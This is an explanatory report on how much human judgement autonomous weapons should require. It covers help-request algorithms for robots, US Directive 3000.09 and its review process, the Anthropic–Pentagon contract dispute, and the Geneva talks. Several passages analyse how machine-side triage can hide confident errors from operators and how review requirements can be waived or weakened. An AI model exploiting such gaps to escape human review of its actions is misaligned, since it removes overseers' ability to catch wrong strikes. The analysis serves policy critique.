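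A request for help wastes a person's time if the person cannot fix the machine's problem. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used data from 134 simulated missions in tunnel-like surroundings to train an exploration robot to predict both how well it would do alone and how much a person would help. The software gained a point for each step in which the robot explored new ground and lost a point for each step in which it did not. An alert that led to useful help earned a further reward, which grew with the area gained. The software lost a point for an alert only if the help achieved nothing, or if nobody answered and the robot made progress anyway.

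Twenty people then each supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it followed a fixed rule, sending an alert when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had found no new ground in 10 seconds. In the remaining session it used the learned policy.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
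| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload as rated by participants | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy sent fewer alerts, and they were more useful on average, although more than a third still had no benefit. Participants' trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions. This is the best evidence so far that a robot can learn to interrupt people less without losing performance, but it comes from a small group of mostly novices doing one kind of task.

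While supervising the robot, the participants also looked at pictures of objects it had detected, then accepted or rejected its labels, a job that resembles approving targets. Jiang and colleagues measured exploration, alerts, workload and trust, but not the accuracy of these checks, so the experiment can't show whether people judged the objects better when the robot interrupted them less.

The reward would also cause problems if a designer copied it for a weapon. Cancelling an attack produces no progress, so the software would treat an alert that led to a cancellation as wasted and learn to send fewer like it. The designer could reward correct cancellations instead, but would need a way to tell which were correct.

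### Several machines and few supervisors

When several machines need help at once, something has to decide which one gets it. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) used software that imitates the user to make this choice. Each of the study's twelve participants first managed four simulated robots in a video game and freely chose which one to steer. From these choices, the software learned to score how much a robot in a given situation needed the user. In its model, the chance that the user picks a robot grows exponentially with that robot's score and also depends on the other robots' scores.

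The participants then managed twelve robots. In some trials they chose which robot to switch to, and in others the software switched them every 15 time steps to the robot with the highest score. The teams did significantly better with automatic switching. In a separate test with a simulated user, whose true preferences the researchers knew, the software picked the right robot 79 percent of the time. A simpler model, which treated every robot the user had passed over as needing no help, picked the right one 32 percent of the time.

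Swamy and colleagues also tried showing all the robots and highlighting the one the software recommended. Users in that pilot found this confusing and preferred automatic switching, in which the software decided what they saw. The software had learned from people who could still watch four robots at once, but a user who always follows the switch cannot notice that another robot needed help more.

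Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended the problem to several supervisors and proposed a measure of success, the return on human effort:

return on human effort = (supervisors ÷ robots) × total task reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

The first fraction makes fleets of different sizes comparable, and the 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps. Suppose 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 600 tasks and use 59 units of human time. The return is 0.1 × 600 ÷ (1 + 59), which is 1. If the supervisors use only 29 units for the same tasks, the return doubles.

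At each time step, Hoque and colleagues' software gives every robot a priority and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest priorities. Robots that have failed and need a reset come first, then those uncertain what to do, then those likely to fail soon. During an initial period, failed robots instead stand idle while the supervisors teach a few of the others, because the lessons improve the policy the whole fleet shares. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free.

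In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, this ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. But the supervisors were computer programs, and the researchers assumed that, unlike Cummings and Mitchell's operators, they always knew what was going on and could switch between robots without delay. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the ranking did only slightly better than the alternatives. One reason was that uncertainty became a poorer guide to when a robot needed help. People pushing a block towards a goal may choose any of several equally good pushes, and a robot that has learned from them is uncertain which to use, even though any of them would work.

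Return on human effort is a problematic measure for weapons because it counts all human time against the score. A supervisor who approves a target after two seconds scores better than one who studies it for thirty, unless the longer look changes the task reward.

More recent work casts doubt on ranking machines one by one. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied software agents that share one person, such as two coding programs that both have a question for the same developer. Their model adds a penalty for each period a task remains unfinished, each search an agent makes for the answer, each interruption, and the time taken to reply. They proved that no rule applied to each agent separately is always optimal, because answering one question delays all the others. An agent's uncertainty is also not enough to decide when it should ask, because an agent with other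 work to do may gain by asking early and working while it waits. In 864 artificial cases, a policy that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other incurred penalties that were, on average, 18 to 31 percent lower than those of three standard rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly.

### Confident errors

All these methods leave some mistakes unseen. In an invented example with plausible proportions, a group of drones makes 1,000 detections of enemy vehicles, of which 20 are wrong. The operator has time to answer 50 requests, so the software sends the 50 detections it is least sure of. These include 12 of the errors, so the operator doesn't see the other 8.

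| | Wrong detections | Correct detections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the operator | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Not sent | 8 | 942 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

This uses the operator's limited time well. The 50 detections the machine asks about include 12 errors, whereas 50 picked at random would include one on average. If the operator corrects all 12, the error rate drops from 2 percent to 0.8 percent. At 30 seconds each, the requests take 25 minutes, while checking every detection would take more than eight hours.

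But no human reviews the eight errors the software made with high confidence, so if the drones are armed, they may attack eight wrong vehicles. Asking for help slightly more often might not catch these errors, because the software gave them higher confidence scores than many correct detections. The software was also right in 38 of the 50 cases it sent to the operator, and an operator who answers "yes" three times out of four may start to answer "yes" from habit.

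*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a real experiment that used the same measure, the fraction of errors that no reviewer sees. The researchers took 720 chatbot-style answers, made half of them wrong on purpose, and allowed 20 percent to be reviewed. About 60 percent of the wrong answers went unreviewed. No ranking of the answers could have done better, because there were 360 errors and only 144 reviews. In the invented example, there are more reviews than errors, and the errors escape because the software is confident about them.

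Park and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which answers to review. One ranked answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The other multiplied that likelihood by the severity of the error and by how easily a reviewer could correct it from the evidence. The second ranking led to many more corrections. But in the run that the researchers broke down by error type, it gave reviewers none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because these are hard to correct. Weapon software that ranked its requests this way might not ask a person about cases that a sensor image cannot settle, such as whether a man with his arms raised is surrendering.

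### Judgements that are due when nothing has gone wrong

Even software that recognised every object correctly could fail to ask for help when a human needs to make a judgement. Suppose a drone correctly identifies an enemy tank with 99 percent confidence, and the tank is parked beside a hospital. The drone has found what its operators told it to find, its route is clear, and the attack will probably succeed, so none of the methods described so far would make it ask for help. But the attack would endanger the patients, and someone has to judge whether the military gain justifies that danger, however sure the software is about the tank.

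The methods are built around task failure because their inventors wanted robots to finish more tasks. Failure is the only reason for a towel-folding robot to involve a person, but a weapon has other reasons, so its requests may not come when human judgement is needed. Directive 3000.09 separately specifies when a weapon must seek further input from its operator, and a weapon could ask for help every time its uncertainty crosses the threshold and still not meet that requirement.

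Designers can separate requests for help from requests for authorisation. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for supervising a team of aircraft in a simulated contested setting. The human sets the mission's aims and limits, gives authorisation and handles exceptions, which are the cases in which an aircraft needs help. The aircraft handle urgent movements themselves. A designer could require authorisation even when the aircraft needs no help.

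The methods also let the machine choose what the human sees. If the software refers 50 of 1,000 detections to an operator, the operator has no independent way to tell whether it misjudged any of the other 950. Regularly checking a random sample of those 950 could reveal errors. But if the software were wrong about eight of them, a sample of 50 would more often than not contain no errors, so finding a problem would take many rounds of checks.

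### Setting the threshold by the stakes

Defenders of these methods can reply that the threshold can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a mistake would be terrible, the designer can make the machine ask even when an error is very unlikely. In the simplest version, the machine asks whenever the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the burden of asking.

Researchers have tested this idea, but not on weapons. Gaus and colleagues varied the penalty for an error from half the penalty for a deferral to 20 times that penalty. The best policy was to accept every prediction at the low end of this range and to defer most of them at the high end. Their formula finds the best threshold for deferring, given the two penalties, but people have to supply the penalties.

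Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, ran a larger test on 15 datasets that included loan defaults, card fraud, medical diagnoses and truck failures. Their software lists the labels that remain plausible for each case. If exactly one remains, it acts, and otherwise it passes the case to a person. The standard way of setting the cut-off guarantees that the list contains the true label in a chosen share of all cases, such as 90 percent. When one label is rare, the software can meet this guarantee and still almost always leave that label out when it is the true one. In the worst cases, the list included the true label for less than 1 percent of the rare examples. Setting a separate cut-off for each label raised the share of rare examples whose list included the true label by 61.7 percentage points on average. Combined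 with human review, separate cut-offs also lowered the total cost of decisions, under a cost model that allows for reviewers' mistakes.

This matters for weapons because civilians may be rare among the detections, and a good average could hide a failure to recognise them. But a separate cut-off works only if the designers have enough labelled examples of civilians who resemble those the weapon will encounter. An enemy who uses decoys or drives civilian cars makes that condition harder to meet.

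Giving more weight to severe errors doesn't guarantee that a person will review them, either. The second ranking that Park and colleagues tested did this, but it also favoured errors that were easy to correct, so it left more of the severe ones unreviewed than the ranking by likelihood alone.

The invented example shows a further difficulty with the reply. The 950 unsent detections contain eight errors, or about one in 119. If the operator would catch them all, checking all 950 would prevent one wrong attack for every 119 checks, which take about an hour at 30 seconds each. Anyone who thinks that preventing an attack on the wrong vehicle is worth more than an hour of an operator's time should therefore want a person to check every detection, and then the method saves no labour. This reasoning changes when delay is itself dangerous, as it is for a ship under missile attack, because the delay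 from each request then matters far more than the operator's time.

Designers could also require approval for certain kinds of attack, such as any attack near a hospital, regardless of the probabilities. The drone in the earlier example would then have to request approval before attacking the tank, if its software had the hospital's location.

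## What does United States policy require of the human?

United States policy requires the armed forces to build weapons that allow human judgement, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The main rules, in the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, set no limit on the number of machines one person may supervise and no minimum time for examining a target. They do require weapons to stay within limits of time and area that match their commander's intentions. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

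President Trump's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on September 3, 2026, and by early December the department had apparently published no new version. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest public version.

### A duty to design for judgement

The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The duty is to make judgement possible, so a designer can fulfil it even if a tired operator later approves a target without looking.

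The people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may fire. The directive does not require a drone that finds a tank beside a hospital to wait for human approval before attacking, so a commander who knows about the hospital may weigh the danger to the patients before launch.

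The department has never defined "appropriate". The *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term". The appropriate level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of one weapon. The research service adds that judgement means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

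Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must keep control over the choice of targets. This condition is the closest thing in the directive to a "human in the loop", a phrase it never uses, and it applies only to semi-autonomous weapons.

There is a good argument for flexibility. A rule that gave operators at least 30 seconds per target would cripple a ship's defence against missiles, yet 30 seconds might be far too short for a strike in a city. But flexibility also leaves critics, testers and courts without a fixed level of judgement that they can show a weapon fails to meet.

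The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets.

### Limits, displays, tests and off switches

The clause that most directly affects an operator's work requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period, an area and any other constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, concludes from the addition of area that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version.

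However, the directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander might intend a drone to search one valley for an hour or a whole province for two days, and either search would satisfy the clause if the drone stayed within the intended area and time.

When an attack runs over its limits, a designer can have the weapon either ask the operator for input or break off. Asking takes up the operator's time and needs a working radio link, while breaking off takes none of the operator's time and works even under jamming. An engineer who wants one person to supervise more machines can therefore have them break off every such attack. This saves work without weakening control, though some targets will be missed.

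The clause offers less protection when a weapon identifies the wrong target with high confidence. If a drone is about to attack the wrong vehicle within its set area and time, the clause does not require it to seek human input unless the attack would break another constraint set by the commander.

The directive requires displays and controls that trained operators can easily understand, so that they can make informed decisions about targets. These must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. A display could meet these conditions for one drone and still be useless to an operator who has forty drones and no time to read it. The directive contains nothing on how many weapons one person may operate.

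Testing might reveal such an overload. The department must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt, and it lists human error and faulty interaction between person and machine among the causes of failure. But testers have to decide how much overload is too much. The 2012 directive required them to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls softer. The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It gives no figure for those levels, though it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

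Operators also need clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. For weapons that use AI, the department's ethical principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate any system that behaves in unintended ways. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon must also let the operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. But the department does not require every autonomous weapon to have a supervisor, and the directive does not explain how a person would switch off a weapon that jamming has cut off from its operator.

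### Review by senior officials

Most autonomous weapons outside a few exempt uses must pass a special review twice, in addition to the usual process for buying weapons. The first review comes before formal development, which starts once engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design. It requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-ranking military officer. The second comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Fielding means operational use, which includes using prototypes in real operations but excludes experiments and exercises.

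At the development stage, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgement when the armed forces use the weapon as planned. They also check the limits on time and area, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need the developers to have demonstrated that the weapon, its displays, the tactics and the training together allow commanders and operators to exercise judgement. They also need testers to have shown that the software can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

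A study of operators' workload would matter most in the fielding review. If a trial showed that operators could not keep up with their machines, the three officials would have grounds to refuse approval. They could also approve a weapon without seeing such a study, because the directive does not specify what counts as a demonstration.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
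- Operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against attacks that are very fast or that involve many weapons at once (saturation attacks). They may select only materiel, the military term for equipment.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

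The exemption for saturation attacks covers the case where approving each shot is least practical, and most of the targets have nobody on board. However, Scharre also counts aircraft and vehicles as materiel, and these may carry people.

The department widened these exemptions in 2023. Under the old rules, Scharre notes, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now the weapon can be elsewhere on a network. A new exemption for defending uncrewed vessels does not require the attack to be urgent or overwhelming, so the department could put a supervised air-defence system on an uncrewed ship without special approval. For anyone worried about distant supervision, this exemption is probably the most important change in the 2023 text, because it removes both the people nearby and the senior officials' check.

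An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's other requirements, including human judgement, testing and legal review. Officials must also document why it is exempt before formal development and again before fielding.

Little is known about how the review works in practice. A department spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, and an official who briefed campaigners in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department in 2026 as still largely unforthcoming. Tan thinks the natural reading of the policy is that the US military currently authorises no offensive fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service stresses that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. Both can be right, because the policy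 could allow these weapons subject to approval without any having been approved.

### Waivers and notice to Congress

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. The 2012 wording joined the officials with "and", and Scharre reads the change to "or" as meaning that they no longer all have to agree. He calls the waiver an "escape clause".

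The waiver removes only the senior approvals. The armed services still have to design the weapon for human judgement, test it and review its legality, but no senior official has to confirm that they have done so before troops use it. The directive puts no time limit on a waiver.

Congress has added three reporting rules. The secretary of defense must tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive, and must report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The newest rule, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA), covers waivers. Within 30 days of a waiver, the secretary must give the committees the reason for it, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. The notice must be unclassified, but it can have a classified annex.

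These rules make it harder to waive the review in secret. But Congress doesn't get a vote, and troops could use the weapon for up to a month before the committees learn of the waiver.

### A test case: from approval to veto

Suppose an armed drone finds vehicles and attacks each one only after its operator approves. The operator selects the targets, so the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The army then changes the software so that the drone notifies the operator of each target and attacks after 30 seconds unless the operator objects.

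The drone has become an operator-supervised autonomous weapon because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input. The operator's silence does not count as selecting a target. The directive covers autonomous weapons made by modifying existing non-autonomous ones, so this drone needs senior approval before formal development of the change and again before fielding, even if its hardware is identical. None of the exemptions applies, because the drone attacks vehicles in general and is not defending anything.

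Other changes have different results:

| Change | Class afterwards | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The drone moves from approval to a veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, twice |
| A crewed ship's gun moves from approval to a veto, for use only against mass missile attacks | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| The drone still needs approval, but operators now spend 2 seconds on each target instead of 30 | Semi-autonomous | No |
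| After approval of the veto version, the army cuts the time to object from 30 seconds to 5 | Operator-supervised autonomous | Only if the change substantially departs from what officials approved |

The third row shows a weakness in sorting weapons by who selects the target. An operator who approves a target after two seconds may exercise less judgement than one who has two minutes to veto it, yet only the weapon with the veto goes to a senior review.

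The last row is less clear. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. The list does not include the time an operator has to object or the number of weapons per operator. The reviewers could set both in their approval, and commanders would then have to comply, because the directive requires them to use weapons consistently with their testing, training and approval. If the reviewers set neither, an army could increase operators' workload considerably without a new review.

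Commanders in the field cannot make the change from approval to veto on their own, because the heads of the US combatant commands, who run operations, need the senior approvals to modify a weapon to work outside the exemptions. But some weapons can already act alone. Tan describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission but leave the final decision to an operator. Scharre reads the directive as requiring review of any weapon with an autonomous mode. But the wording refers to modes in which a weapon is "intended" to function autonomously, so the makers of a drone with an unused ability to act alone could argue that it needs no review until someone plans to use that ability.

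A weapon can also be hard to classify when a person selects a group of targets. In an example from Tan, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. Adding a veto would not settle the swarm's class, because that depends on whether the original selection still covers the scattered tanks.

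### Criticism and replies

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. It also criticises the removal of several references to "control". In its view, control covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm, so a commander who has judged well but cannot stop the weapon does not have control. A department official replied that the changes were for technical accuracy and that the word had caused confusion about how control differs from judgement.

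Human Rights Watch's larger complaint is that the directive prohibits nothing. The department may field an autonomous weapon that targets people if senior officials approve it, and in an emergency it can skip their approval. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that target people and on weapons that operate without meaningful human control. It also wants the department to be open about its reviews. The directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones.

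Scharre's notes on the 2023 version partly answer the charge of vagueness. He considers the new definition of a "specific target group" the most significant clarification, because it limits how much a weapon can do by itself and still count as semi-autonomous. He also welcomes the check on risks to non-targets and the rule that altered weapons need new approval. These changes make it clearer which weapons need review, but not how much judgement a reviewed weapon must allow, which was Human Rights Watch's point.

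Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics have misunderstood the directive's purpose. Human Rights Watch had called the 2012 version the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. Kahn replies that it restricted neither development nor use, and only told officials which weapons needed extra scrutiny. Some leaders inside the department made a similar mistake and treated the review as a barrier to building autonomous weapons. Kahn is right about the text, but her correction doesn't answer Human Rights Watch's later objection that the directive bans nothing.

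The US government has a more direct argument against a ban. In a 2018 paper summarised by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automating the identification and selection of targets can make strikes more accurate and endanger fewer civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, banning it would lead to more deaths. Test results are needed to tell whether it is true, but none from a senior review are public.

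### The dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute in early 2026 showed how much weight the directive carries. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

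The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote publicly that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly replied that current AI was not reliable enough to power such weapons without endangering troops and civilians.

If the department did not want the weapons, the restriction would have had little effect on it for the time being. The argument was partly about who sets the limits. A contract would have bound the department until both sides agreed to change it, whereas the department can revise its own directive. A promise to stay within the law excludes few autonomous weapons because Congress has passed no general ban on them. Senator Elissa Slotkin told Axios for *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026)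 that the dispute arose because Congress had not put clear limits on AI in lethal weapons.

On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority decided that the department had enough reason to treat Claude as a security risk in its systems, but did not decide what human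 role the law requires in an attack.

### The order to update the directive

Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires an annual review of the directive. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while making sure systems are reliable and controllable.

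The memorandum leaves open whether the department should keep the standard of appropriate human judgement. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Correcting the software the day after a wrong strike is corrective action, so this definition could be weaker than the directive's definition of operator supervision, under which a person must be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

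Another provision, in response to the Anthropic dispute, requires that no company be able to disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the armed forces if a supplier changes its mind, but it doesn't make a weapon's operator any more able to stop the weapon.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who used to direct the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, writes that people already expected an update to the rules. He thinks an update makes sense given the pace of technology, but that everything depends on its content. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, wants Congress to write the revised rules into law once the department issues them.

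Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, was more worried. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth on June 12 that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. An enemy might even provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, in the hope that the host country would then close its bases or airspace to US forces. His letter contained six numbered questions, with answers due by June 26:

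1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including from software that recommends targets?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use such incidents to undermine US access to allied territory?
3. How is it balancing fast adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation?
4. What protects civilians in host countries?
5. Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and how often?
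6. Who is responsible for reducing civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have its own staff for this?

Gallego also asked about measures to offset any change that limited human judgement. He did not ask how many weapons one operator may supervise or how much time an operator needs for each decision, though the answers would show more about whether the operator can exercise judgement.

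There was still no sign of a published update three months after the deadline. On December 2, Vincent reported milestones from the plan for the new Autonomous Warfare Command. They include guidance to the armed forces by December 4 and the choice of a commander by January 7, but no revised directive. The department may have finished a version without releasing it, in which case the law would still require the department to inform the defence committees within 30 days.

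### Proposals for the next version

The update could change which systems count as weapons. People now tend to apply the directive to the drone or missile that delivers the force. Under the wider definition CSIS proposes, a program that assigned targets to a hundred drones and launched them without an operator's approval would also need senior review, even if each drone only flew to the coordinates it received.

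The current exclusion for systems that are not weapons could let developers argue that targeting software is merely an information tool. The proposal would close that gap and help officials find where a machine makes the choice. But Bondar and Mande's definition still depends on whether the software needs an operator. If a person approves its target list with one click, the software stays outside the category of autonomous weapons, however little that person has examined.

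Bondar and Mande want the United States to adopt autonomy faster. A wider definition would send more of its systems to senior review, which they see as a way to bring the software under proper assurance and accountability. The extra reviews could also slow the programmes they favour or lead officials to ask for more waivers.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the department to make sure that personnel actually "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive's central sentence requires only that weapons be designed to let them do so. The draft would also write the senior review into law, so the department could no longer abolish it by changing its policy.

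Other provisions would affect operators' daily work more directly. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, and give the people in charge enough data to monitor them. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each target they selected. The department would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use these records to check how often operators overruled the machine and how long they took, if the department also recorded those details.

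Some members of Congress want stricter rules. Slotkin's bill would forbid lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation, and one from Adam Schiff would give a designated commander final authority over any use of force by these weapons, MeriTalk reported. Slotkin's bill would probably outlaw the veto arrangement in the test case, because the drone attacks unless the operator stops it. The committee's draft would allow it if the operator could supervise and intervene. The draft would leave it to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed cutting by two-thirds, to establish that such weapons work reliably against adaptive enemies.

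## What do other governments and the Geneva talks require?

No international rule yet sets how closely a person must supervise an autonomous weapon. The law of war (international humanitarian law) applies to these weapons as to any others. Governments have been discussing additional rules in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed on a list of elements for a possible agreement, and in November they gave experts two years to draw one up, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. A detailed draft from December 2025 would have armies limit what an autonomous weapon attacks, where, for how long and how many times. It does not limit how many weapons one operator may supervise.

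### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework whose restrictions are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to every member state has done most of the work on autonomous weapons.

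The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its newest protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

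Groups of willing governments, frustrated with the consensus rule, have negotiated treaties outside the CCW before, banning anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Those treaties are much stricter than consensus would have allowed, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. The consensus rule keeps the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons in the talks, though it also lets each of them block the result.

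### The rise and retreat of "meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it called on governments to require such control over individual attacks. That November, the CCW's members agreed to hold talks on autonomous weapons, and several governments took up the phrase at the first meeting, in May 2014. It appealed to them partly because it turned attention from the machine, which nobody could define, to the person. A government could also support the phrase without deciding what made control meaningful.

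Later drafts replaced it with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and by September 2026 delegates were discussing "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" before both nouns. A United Nations transcript shows that Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The September session's programme, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), lists a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

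The change of adjective may matter less than it seems. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), told delegates that the substance of the requirement was more important than the term. For an operator with many weapons, the removal of the reference to individual attacks matters more. Control over each attack implies work that grows with the number of attacks, while the December 2025 draft refers to control over "use and effects", which could allow one decision to cover dozens of attacks.

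### Which weapons the agreed text covers

The September text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that whether a system fits this description depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript of the last day.

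The American directive instead classifies a weapon by its intended use. A drone that can complete an attack alone, but whose makers plan to leave the final decision to an operator, could therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive and autonomous under the Geneva approach. The two approaches are closer on groups of targets. In den Bosch explained that, as in the American directive, a particular formation counts as a specific group if the people planning or carrying out the attack chose it, but a category of target does not.

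The description in the July 2024 draft also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", which might have included a drone whose operator approves each target in two seconds. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed this clause as protection against loopholes. The December 2025 draft does not contain the clause, so a weapon that cannot fire without a click would fall outside the description, even if the operator gives the click little thought.

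In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari identifies another problem. Earlier drafts required a system's parts to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text only requires them to be "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever drone is nearest may attack. The parts that make up the weapon can then change from one attack to the next, and people may not know in advance which parts those will be. In den Bosch told delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

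### What the draft would have armies limit

In den Bosch worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. The version of December 18, 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems), has five measures by which states should ensure human judgement and control:

- A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
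- Effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously.
- No significant change to the mission's parameters by the system itself without human intervention.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself, or both.
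- A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

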